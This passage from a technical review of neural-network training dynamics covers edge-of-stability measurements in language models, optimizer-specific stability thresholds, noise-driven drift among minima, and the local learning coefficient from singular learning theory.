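The drawback of compensation is that it also raises the positive eigenvalues. With full batches and ν = 0.1, it lowers the critical rate by about 9 per cent, nearly the whole width of the tolerance. The result does not seem sensitive to the exact penalty, although the evidence comes from a single checkpoint. At that checkpoint, the sharp transition was absent without compensation but appeared with the estimated penalty of about 408 and with a penalty of 600.

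### Results from 43 to 787 million parameters

Cai and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters, mostly on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The learning rate usually rose during the first 4 per cent of steps, stayed constant, and fell during the last 20 per cent. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs.

A token that seldom appears has a tiny v, so dividing by √v can turn its nearly flat directions into the sharpest ones when the token occurs in a measurement batch. The experiments therefore used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257 and excluded sequences with rare tokens from the measurement data, which left 94 per cent of it. The measured threshold thus describes ordinary text, without the spikes that rare tokens can cause.

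Both edges appeared at every model size. After the initial rise in learning rate, ν was generally below 0.1, and the critical learning rate was often close to the one in use. The table gives counts for runs of the three larger sizes at moderate peak learning rates, with ten checkpoints per run from the constant phase.

| Parameters | Peak learning rates | Critical rate 0.9–1.1 times the training rate | Critical rate 0.9–1.2 times the training rate | At the edge of convexity |
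|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | up to 0.01 | 35 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| 344 million | up to 0.005 | 31 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| 787 million | up to 0.00125 | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

About 61 per cent of these checkpoints meet the strict criterion for the edge of stability, and 88 per cent meet the looser one. Only 77 per cent meet the criterion for the edge of convexity. At the others, the estimated smallest eigenvalue was not negative or ν exceeded 0.1. The abstract describes the edge of convexity as always observed, which is true of the runs as a whole but not of every checkpoint.

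*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) supports the main result with a different construction. It compares a 150-million-parameter transformer, trained on three billion tokens, to a convex quadratic model of the loss at intermediate checkpoints. In one regime, any increase in the learning rate or decrease in batch size could make the quadratic model diverge.

### Where training leaves the edge

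The first exception is small batches. In the 43-million-parameter model, the critical rate stayed close to the training rate for most of the run with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences. With batches of 256, no learning rate in the grid made the simulation diverge after step 3,600. The learning rate also differed between these runs, because Cai and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the batch size. It fell from 0.002 at a batch size of 512 to about 0.0014 at 256, so even if the critical rate had not changed, it would be 1.4 times the training rate.

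The batch size at which the edge appears varies with the data. Across five text collections, this batch size had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest batch size that kept the final loss within 0.3 per cent of the best, but five points are too few to establish a general rule.

Training can also leave the edge when the learning rate falls. In the small image classifier of 2021, cutting the learning rate made the sharpness rise until it met the new threshold. In the 43-million-parameter language model, an abrupt cut from 0.002 to 60 per cent of that value left the critical rate at a median of 1.3 times the new rate, and a cut to 45 per cent left it at 1.4 times. No later checkpoint was at the edge in either case. If the critical rate had not changed, these medians would be about 1.7 and 2.2, so the curvature apparently rose, but not enough to bring training back to the edge. After a cut to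 70 per cent, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 checkpoints when the peak rate was 0.008 and at none when it was 0.0005.

Negative curvature also weakened. When the learning rate decayed gradually, the most negative eigenvalue rose from about −850 to between −540 and −56 once the rate was below half its peak, and ν fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

Very large learning rates have the opposite effect. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average about a tenth of the rate in use. Training continued even though the quadratic approximation of the loss diverged almost immediately, but the final loss was higher than at moderate rates. Larger models entered this regime at lower learning rates. For the model with 787 million parameters, the critical rate was below 0.9 times the training rate at 44 of 50 checkpoints with peak rates of 0.0025 or more. Yet this model trained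 best at a peak rate of 0.0025, so the critical learning rate is not the highest useful one.

### Curvature at billions of parameters

The simulation needs many Hessian-vector products, and two other groups reached larger models by measuring less.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, measure how far the parameters can move along the current update before the loss rises. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the loss rises. They find η_c by doubling or halving a trial rate and then narrowing the interval, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

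For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. It can therefore be much lower than the sharpness when the gradient has only a small component along the sharpest direction. For the loss ½(x² + 10y²), the sharpness is 10 everywhere, but critical sharpness is 9.9 at (1, 1) and 1.1 at (1, 0.01).

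In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, Kalra and colleagues found that the preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, stayed at the predicted threshold while the rate was constant, and increased again as the rate decayed. The critical sharpness changed similarly but oscillated below the threshold in the constant phase. This is compatible with the exits from the edge of stability that Cai and colleagues observed, since sharpness can rise more slowly than the threshold during decay.

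Critical sharpness was also measured in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. After an early drop, it rose throughout four trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of further training. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale. It does not show that the model was at the edge of stability, because the learning rate was falling at the same time and critical sharpness may not equal the preconditioned sharpness.

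*Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) tracks the preconditioned sharpness itself at every training step. It uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the top eigenvector. This can take many multiplications from a random start, so the method starts from the previous step's result. In a four-layer transformer where the top eigenvector could be computed exactly, that eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians (about six degrees) per step, and five multiplications gave an accurate estimate.

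They trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers (0.64, 1 and 3 billion parameters) at a peak learning rate of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly. In the two deeper models, curvature surged while the learning rate was rising, and both models diverged. The surges coincided with the instability, but this does not show which caused the other. The published curves are normalized, so they do not show how close the curvature came to 38/η.

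Ramasinghe and colleagues' remedy, architecture warm-up, starts training with a shallow network. Half of the layers begin with almost all their weights at zero, so they pass their input on unchanged. After the learning rate has reached its peak, these layers start training in four groups, 500 steps apart. On FineWeb, with a learning rate set high to provoke instability, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 25.0. The best of three established stabilization methods reached 49.9, and the unmodified model diverged. At a more usual peak rate of 0.0004, architecture warm-up without any learning-rate warm-up only matched the standard recipe's convergence, although training was more stable. The experiments support the idea that a shallower start tolerates larger steps, but they don't isolate the effect of curvature,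 because depth changes other properties of the network too.

### Thresholds that depend on the optimizer

The value 38/η comes from a quadratic with a fixed preconditioner, and other optimizers have their own predicted thresholds. *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared these thresholds with measured curvature for 13 optimizers, each at five learning rates, on a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with full batches. The measured curvature ranged from 0.79 to 21.07 times the predicted threshold.

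| Optimizer | Measured curvature divided by predicted threshold |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with the learning rate |
| Standard momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 to 21.07, rising with the learning rate |

AdaGrad divides each gradient by the root of the sum of all its past squares. The low end of the overall range is partly due to how Lee and Lee measured the ratio, since they took medians only between its first rise above 0.75 and its last fall below it. The large values are harder to explain this way. The prediction worked well for Adam and AdamW, the usual choices in language-model training.

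To remove the offsets, they replace the largest eigenvalue with the curvature along the actual step. Their ratio divides the loss increase due to curvature by the decrease that the gradient alone predicts. Its median stayed at or below about 1 for every optimizer. But the ratio is exactly 1 whenever a step leaves the loss unchanged, so it will be close to 1 in any phase where the net change per step is small compared with the predicted decrease. It measures how much of the predicted decrease each step loses to curvature, rather than a limit on stability.

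In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the same researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 1 for ten optimizers that differ only in how they combine past gradients. After they adjusted for the total weight each optimizer gives a gradient, the choice of optimizer had little effect on sharpness or loss until training approached the edge. They left preconditioning out, so the result does not cover Adam.

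### Muon

Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer for language models, treats each weight matrix as a unit. The matrix of averaged gradients has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon steps approximately along UVᵀ, which gives all directions the same strength.

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived the preconditioner implied by Muon's step and measured the preconditioned sharpness in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The sharpness rose above the predicted threshold of (2 + 2β)/η, yet training did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the sharpest directions, but they did not test this.

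Another possibility is that the largest eigenvalue is the wrong measure for Muon. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, define a generalized sharpness that measures step length in a way suited to each optimizer. For Muon-like methods, the length of a step is the largest singular value of the update matrix. In their experiments, this sharpness rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η.

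Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, measured generalized sharpness in a language model with 130 million parameters, mostly using Muon without momentum. At four learning rates, a normalized version of this sharpness approached 2/η while the rate was constant. At the classical edge, ηλ = 2, gradient descent on a one-parameter quadratic leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses its previous step. With Muon, the curvature along the actual step came close to the level at which the expected loss stays the same, but successive steps were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.05 and −0.03 instead of −1.

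They also doubled the learning rate partway through training. At first the loss was expected to rise at each step, but the run later returned towards balance and finished with a lower validation loss than the run with the original rate. As with AdamW, learning rates beyond the edge of stability could still be useful.

### Untested scales and optimizers

For AdamW, the compensated simulation has covered models up to 787 million parameters, all with normalized attention inputs and gated attention, two architectural changes that make training more stable. The measurements at three and seven billion parameters are of the largest eigenvalue or the curvature along the update, and neither shows how negative the smallest eigenvalue is. Cai and colleagues name Muon as an open case for their test. Chen and colleagues made some of their Muon measurements on a one-billion-parameter model, but they tested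 the momentum practitioners use on only a 130-million-parameter model, and their theory does not include it.

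## How training chooses among connected minima

The stability threshold determines which parts of a valley gradient descent can settle in, but not the exact end point. That depends on four things: where the run starts, which stretches are too sharp for the learning rate, a slow drift caused by gradient noise, and slow movement near highly degenerate points.

### Starting point and learning rate

The loss ½(xy − 1)² has an exact identity that separates the first two influences. Let r = xy − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent replaces x by x − ηry and y by y − ηrx. Squaring both and subtracting gives

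x² − y² → (1 − η²r²)(x² − y²).

With very small steps, the factor stays so close to 1 that x² − y² keeps its initial value. Only one point on each branch of the curve xy = 1 has that value, so the starting point determines which minimum the run reaches. The table compares this prediction with the three earlier runs, which used η = 0.5.

| Start | x² − y² at the start | End with very small steps | End with η = 0.5 |
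|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | (1.20, 0.83) | (1.19, 0.84) |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | (1.55, 0.64) | (1.54, 0.65) |
| (2.1, 0.5) | 4.16 | (2.09, 0.48) | (1.74, 0.57) |

In the first two runs, the learning rate makes almost no difference. In the third, the end point reached with small steps has a sharpness of 4.62, above the threshold of 4. With the larger steps, the error grew there, which reduced x² − y² until the run reached the stable part of the valley. The run then stopped far from the flattest minimum at (1, 1), because the identity implies that x² − y² cannot change once r is zero. The learning rate therefore excludes the sharpest part of the valley but does not favor flatter minima within the rest. Small random batches exclude more of the valley, since mean-square stability limits the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix as well as its largest eigenvalue.

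In larger models, the solution also depends on where training starts. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. From five random starts, stochastic gradient descent always fitted the points perfectly, but each run produced a visibly different curve. When they added fresh random noise to the target values at every step, runs from ten random starts all produced simple curves with few bends.

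### Drift from noisy labels

The same two-parameter loss shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose that at each step the target is 1 + δ or 1 − δ with equal probability. The average loss is still constant along the curve xy = 1. But the error on each step is now r ∓ δ, so it never settles at zero, and the identity becomes

x² − y² → (1 − η²(r ∓ δ)²)(x² − y²).

Near the curve, the squared error averages about δ², so x² − y² shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step until x and y are equal in size. On the positive branch, this happens at x = y = 1. The sharpness along the curve is √((x² − y²)² + 4), so it falls to its minimum of 2.

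With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.000025. A run that starts at (2, 0.5) has an initial sharpness of 4.25, which falls to about 3.0 after 20,000 steps and 2.3 after 50,000. After 100,000 steps, the run fluctuates around (1.08, 0.93).

The identity is special to this loss, but the mechanism is general. Noise knocks the parameters off the valley floor and curvature pulls them back. Steeper walls bring larger noise and a stronger pull, and the two effects cancel, so the average squared displacement across the valley is about ½ηδ² whatever the sharpness S. As in self-stabilization, a displacement d adds ½d²∇S to the gradient. On average this is ¼ηδ²∇S, so a step moves the parameters by

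−¼η²δ²∇S

along the floor. The floor is level, but a run that jitters across it has a higher average loss where the walls are steeper.

### The general theorems

Blanc and colleagues proved that the same drift occurs in any network with smooth outputs, squared error and independent label noise. When the loss curves in many directions, the drift weights the curvature in each direction equally, so it lowers the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian.

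Their theorem applies when the learning rate η is sufficiently small and the run starts within about √η of a perfect fit. If the trace can be lowered to first order without losing the fit, then after η^(−1.6) steps the parameters have almost certainly moved a distance of order η^0.4, and the trace has fallen by a similar amount. Otherwise the parameters stay within η^0.44 of where they started. For η = 0.0001, the first case means 2.5 million steps and a movement of order 0.025. The result is local because the guaranteed movement approaches zero as η does.

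Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to about η⁻² steps, enough for the run to travel a fixed distance along the valley. With t counted in units of η⁻² steps, the path under label noise approaches

dθ/dt = −¼δ² × (gradient of the trace along the surface of minima).

For ½(xy − 1)², this equation makes x² − y² decay at the rate δ², which agrees with the identity. The learning rate affects the speed of the drift but not its path, and halving it makes the drift four times slower.

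The proof takes η to zero while the noise stays fixed. It also assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, that the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of positive eigenvalues everywhere, and that gradient flow from nearby points ends on that surface. In practice η is finite, which causes difficulty in nearly flat directions. Jitter in a direction of curvature λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to become steady, and the drift takes about η⁻² steps, so the two timescales are well separated only if λ is much larger than η. Blanc and colleagues therefore require a learning rate well below the smallest non-zero curvature. When the eigenvalues of a measured spectrum run almost continuously down to zero, there may be no useful learning rate that satisfies this, and movement along the valley becomes hard to distinguish from movement across it.

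Where the assumptions hold, the drift can remove the influence of the starting point. Li and colleagues studied a linear model with d weights, each written as u² − v², where the true weight vector has only κ non-zero entries. From almost any starting point, training with label noise and a small enough learning rate recovers the true weights from a number of examples proportional to κ log d. Gradient descent from a very large, symmetric starting point needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples, its expected error is at least 90 per cent of the error from setting all weights to zero.

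### Noise that leads to sharper minima

The drift depends on the type of noise. Li and colleagues also analyzed noise that is equally strong in every direction of parameter space. With this noise, the parameters wander randomly along the valley but tend to drift toward a lower sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues, instead of a lower sum of the eigenvalues themselves.

With several outputs, label noise can even favour sharper minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier results that stochastic gradient descent approximately minimizes the loss plus η/4 times the average squared batch gradient. Among perfect fits to the noise-free targets, minimizing this sum selects the minimum where gradients fluctuate least. That is also the minimum with the lowest trace if the noise is independent and equally strong across outputs,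 but generally not if some outputs are noisier than others.

They solved the problem exactly for deep linear networks. With two layers, two inputs of variance 1, and a target that copies each input to its own output, the lowest possible trace is 8. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, their formula gives a trace of 18.7. The hidden signal used for the less noisy output also enters the gradients of the weights leading to the noisier one. Shrinking that signal reduces the fluctuations in those gradients, but the second layer then needs larger weights to compensate, and these raise the trace.

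In experiments with fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, sharpness also rose as the label noise became more uneven. In a linear network, switching to full batches stopped the rise, which shows that batch noise caused it. The theory includes only the leading effect of the learning rate, so it doesn't cover the edge of stability. But it shows that the bias toward flat minima in the earlier theorems depends on having a single output or equal noise across outputs.

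The overshooting that Arora and colleagues studied causes a similar drift without noise, as long as the steps have finite size.

### How gradient noise relates to curvature

Label noise simplifies the theory because the covariance of the gradient noise, C, equals δ²H at a perfect fit, where H is the Hessian. Many analyses assume that ordinary batch noise is also proportional to the Hessian. For cross-entropy, the usual argument uses the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. If the predictions match the true distribution of labels, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian and, up to a factor of the batch size, the noise covariance. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) still assumes noise with this structure in its main theorem.

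Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that each training image has one fixed label, which softmax predictions never match exactly at finite weights. The units also differ, since doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C. Any constant of proportionality between C and H must therefore scale with the loss. In a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared error, this constant falls to zero along with the loss, and the drift stops.

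They derive that C follows the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples instead of being proportional to H, the average of the unsquared Hessians. They tested this on the weights of single fully connected layers in small trained networks. The noise variance along up to 1,500 leading eigenvectors of H followed a power law, λ^γ. The table gives the measured exponents for ten classes.

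| Data and network | γ with squared error | γ with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.01 | 1.08 |

Proportionality thus describes squared error well but fits cross-entropy, the case it was meant for, poorly. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the Hessians of individual examples, each of which has one dominant eigenvalue. With cross-entropy, examples where this eigenvalue is large also tend to align with the sharpest directions of the full loss. Replacing the large eigenvalues with their mean moved the exponent towards 1.

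The proof that γ lies between 1 and 2 assumes that no example's loss has negative curvature, and two of the measured values of γ fall slightly below 1. The power law also holds only within individual layers. Its exponent differs between layers, and the layers together need not follow a single power law.

A larger exponent changes both the size and the direction of the drift. If the noise variance is cλ^γ, the average squared displacement in a direction of curvature λ is about ½ηcλ^(γ−1). This is the same in every curved direction when γ = 1, but when γ = 1.5, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature has a tenth of the squared displacement. If c were constant along the valley, the drift would lower the sum of λ^γ instead of the trace. With γ = 1.5, one eigenvalue of 100 would then count as much as 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, whereas in the trace it counts as much as 100. This is only a rough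 guide for cross-entropy, which has no perfect fits to drift along, but it suggests that theories based on proportionality underestimate the effect of the steepest directions and overestimate the noise in nearly flat ones.

### Slowing near degenerate points

Noise that fades with curvature cannot move the parameters far where all curvature is small. Take a model with output ab, a target of 0 and label noise ±δ. Its minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin. At a point (0, b) on one axis, the output still changes in proportion to a, so noise pushes the parameters off the axis and the drift carries them towards the origin, where the curvature is lowest. The drift slows as they approach it. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the distance to the origin typically halves about every 55,000 steps.

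If the output is instead a²b, it does not change to first order in either parameter on the axis a = 0. The gradient there is zero for every noisy label, so the run stays where it is, even though the origin is more degenerate and no loss barrier separates it from the current point.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations of both situations. The models have one or two parameters, and their output is the input multiplied by a polynomial in those parameters. In one two-parameter landscape, the curvature across a line of minima was positive, and runs zigzagged along the line to its most degenerate point, slowing as they approached. In another, the curvature across the line was zero. Runs stopped near the line at scattered positions, and their distance from the most degenerate point stayed constant, even though a Bayesian posterior would concentrate there as data accumulate. Degeneracy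 alone therefore doesn't determine where training ends.

With one parameter and two separate minima, runs could cross the barrier from a minimum with positive curvature to a degenerate one if the learning rate was high enough and the first minimum was sharp enough. Batch size mattered much less. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped within the simulation, with or without momentum.

These results come from synthetic Gaussian data and models that are linear in their input, for which the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point. A real network has some steep directions almost everywhere, so complete sticking may be rare and slowing is more plausible. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also describes the noise as slowing down along degenerate directions. A superlinear relation between noise and curvature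 would strengthen the effect.

### Does learning happen in the steep directions?

The valley floor is level only at the end of training. Before that it usually slopes, and each step moves the parameters down the slope by an amount proportional to η, while the noise drift is proportional to η². Where a run ends therefore depends heavily on its path down the floor, along directions in which the loss hardly curves. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether those directions matter.

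Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so k was ten throughout. In all three networks, the share of the gradient's squared length in these ten directions soon rose close to 1, and the subspace they span changed little after about the first hundred steps. For a small step, the loss falls by the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that steps confined to the top directions would do nearly as well as full gradient steps, and that learning may happen mostly in those directions.

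Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the training that this argument recommends. They used squared error, batches of 50 and three small networks:

| Network | Training data | Learning rate | Top directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected, 200 units wide | 5,000 MNIST digits | 0.01 | 10 |
| Three-layer convolutional | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 | 10 |
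| Two-layer transformer | 1,000 film-review sentences (SST2) | 0.001 | 2 |

The networks trained normally until the top directions held more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length, or about 90 per cent of its squared length. From then on, every step was projected onto the top directions, which were recomputed each time. The loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When the steps instead kept only the small remainder outside the top directions, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. The switch came at a training accuracy of about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer, so the result is not limited to the end of training. Steps confined to the top directions also failed to reduce the loss with cross-entropy, and in VGG11 and ResNet8.

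A quadratic example from Song and colleagues shows where the 2018 inference goes wrong. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²), the learning rate is 0.0001, and each batch adds either 100xy or −100xy to the loss. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), almost entirely in the steep direction, x. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. The x part of the gradient step would by itself reduce the loss by about 0.01, but the noise in the same step adds 0.0125 on average. Movement along x therefore keeps correcting errors introduced by the noise, and the lasting reduction in loss comes from y.

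Song and colleagues confirmed this explanation by changing the batches used to train the MNIST network. When they switched from random to full batches at step 20,000, the gradient's alignment with the top directions vanished almost at once, and it appeared when they switched the other way. Full-batch gradients also align with the top directions at the edge of stability, but there because of the oscillation across the valley. Confined steps failed in that case too, as one would expect from the central flow.

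The 2018 measurement is therefore correct, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Later work mostly supports this correction. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same split when several processors train separately and periodically average their parameters. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) qualifies the correction. Each kind of projected step lowers the expected loss only when the step size is below that kind's limit, and how strongly the gradient aligns with the top directions determines which limit is lower.

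None of this rules out training in some other small subspace. Song and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which ResNet8 was trained on CIFAR-10 in 15 dimensions without losing accuracy, but those dimensions came from the path of a previous run, not from the Hessian. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense. It reports that training restricted to a bulk fails, but defines that bulk by how the final parameters respond to changes in the initial ones.

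The slope hardly changes along a nearly flat direction, but it can be small and persistent. Once the parameters are near the valley floor, most of the lasting fall in the loss comes from following this slope for thousands of steps. Optimizers seem to gain speed by moving further in these directions. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for the transformer by comparing each step with the gradient. With plain gradient descent, the rate was 0.01 in both the nearly flat and the steep directions, while with Adam and momentum it averaged 2.66 in the nearly flat directions and 0.0004 in the steep ones.

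The steep component still helps by holding the run near the valley floor. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed it from the first step onward when training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Runs that did not diverge often matched or exceeded the test accuracy of ordinary training, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. Song and colleagues also found that sharpness rises faster without the steep component, so the run moves into narrower parts of the valley with nothing to bring it back to the floor.

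## Measuring degeneracy beyond the Hessian

Zero Hessian eigenvalues occur along lines of minima, in quartic directions and where sets of minima cross. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, handles all these cases. It measures the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is almost as low as the solution's, instead of counting curved directions.

### Volume near a solution

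Take a minimum θ\* of the expected loss and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts this definition from Watanabe's coefficient for the whole parameter space. When m is 1, the paper interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time the tolerance is halved.

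Four losses on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1 illustrate the definition.

- For x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- For x², it is a strip of width 2√ε and height 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = ½.
- For x² + y⁴, x extends to √ε and y to ε^¼. The area is proportional to √ε · ε^¼ = ε^¾, so λ = ¾.
- For x²y², it is the cross-shaped region where |xy| is below √ε. Its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

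| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | λ | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| x² | 2, 0 | ½ | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | ¾ | 0.11 | 0.0035 |
| x²y² | 0, 0 | ½, with a logarithm | 1.3 | 0.22 |

The losses x² and x² + y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin but different values of λ. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, each quadratic term adds ½ to λ, each quartic term adds ¼, and an unused parameter adds nothing. The size of a nonzero curvature doesn't affect λ. The region where 100x² + 100y² is less than ε is a disc with a hundredth of the area of the disc for x² + y², but its area still shrinks in proportion to ε. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises against thinking of λ as the breadth of a basin.

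If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it, λ is half the number of positive Hessian eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow's 460-parameter linear network has 60 curved directions, so its λ is 30, compared with 230 if the loss curved in all 460 directions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this formula fails when the loss is quartic in some direction or surfaces of minima cross.

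Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates can change the sharpness but not the learning coefficient λ. Every minimum of ½(xy − 1)² has λ = ½, although the sharpness at these minima ranges from 2 to infinity. λ adds information about degeneracy, but determining which of these minima are unstable at learning rate η still requires comparing their sharpness with 2/η.

### The trade-off between loss and degeneracy

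Bayesian inference assigns a probability density to every parameter setting instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior density and, after n training examples, multiplies the density at θ by the probability the network with parameters θ assigns to the data. If the loss L(θ) is the average negative log-probability, this factor is e^(−nL(θ)). Normalizing the product gives the posterior.

The posterior share of a region around θ\* is proportional to the integral of e^(−nL) over that region, as long as the prior is roughly constant there. Grouping the parameters by their excess loss ε turns the integral into

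e^(−nL\*) ∫ e^(−nε) V′(ε) dε,

where L\* is the loss at θ\*. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the remaining integral is a constant times n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the whole expression is called the free energy:

F ≈ nL\* + λ log n + constant.

A multiplicity above 1 subtracts (m − 1) log log n. Regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior.

This derivation uses the expected loss, but the posterior depends on the training loss, which fluctuates around the expected loss. Watanabe proved that the formula still holds under certain conditions. One is that the log-probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, and the kinks in ReLU networks can violate this. Lau and colleagues add that another condition, on the variance of the log-probabilities, may not hold for real data.

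In the formula, n multiplies the loss but only log n multiplies λ. With few examples, the posterior can therefore favour a degenerate solution with a higher loss, then switch to a less degenerate solution that fits better as the data grows. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ once there is enough data. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to try to steer which algorithm a network learns.

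### A switch in a toy model

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found such a switch in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. Each input has a bias and a pair of weights, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. At one critical point, the six arrows form a regular hexagon. At another, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

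The network has 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together does not change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 curved directions and λ = 8.5. At the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can also vary freely, which leaves 14 curved directions and λ = 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819. The free energy of the hexagon minus that of the pentagon is then

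−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75,

where the constant comes from the prior, which favours small weights.

| Examples, n | Free-energy difference | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 2,000 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 300 | 5.1 | 170 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 601 | 0 | even |
| 1,000 | −7.4 | 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. The two solutions appear in the predicted order, but the close match in the number of examples is less certain. Without the constant, the formula predicts a switch at about 445 examples, and they estimated only the prior's part of the constant. They also used the full squared error as the loss, although their stated probability model contains half of it. Halving the error would move the predicted switch to about 1,300 examples.

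The experiment supports the free-energy trade-off, but it does not test whether λ improves on the Hessian, because λ is half the number of curved directions at both of these critical points.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent. The loss levelled off at values that matched known critical points, and when it dropped to a lower plateau, the estimated coefficient rose. Some runs moved from a square arrangement to a pentagon, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the posterior strongly favours the hexagon at the 1,000 examples used.

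### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly. In 2026, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gave an algorithm that computes it for every polynomial in two variables, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gave upper bounds for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions. Researchers have to estimate λ for larger nonlinear networks.

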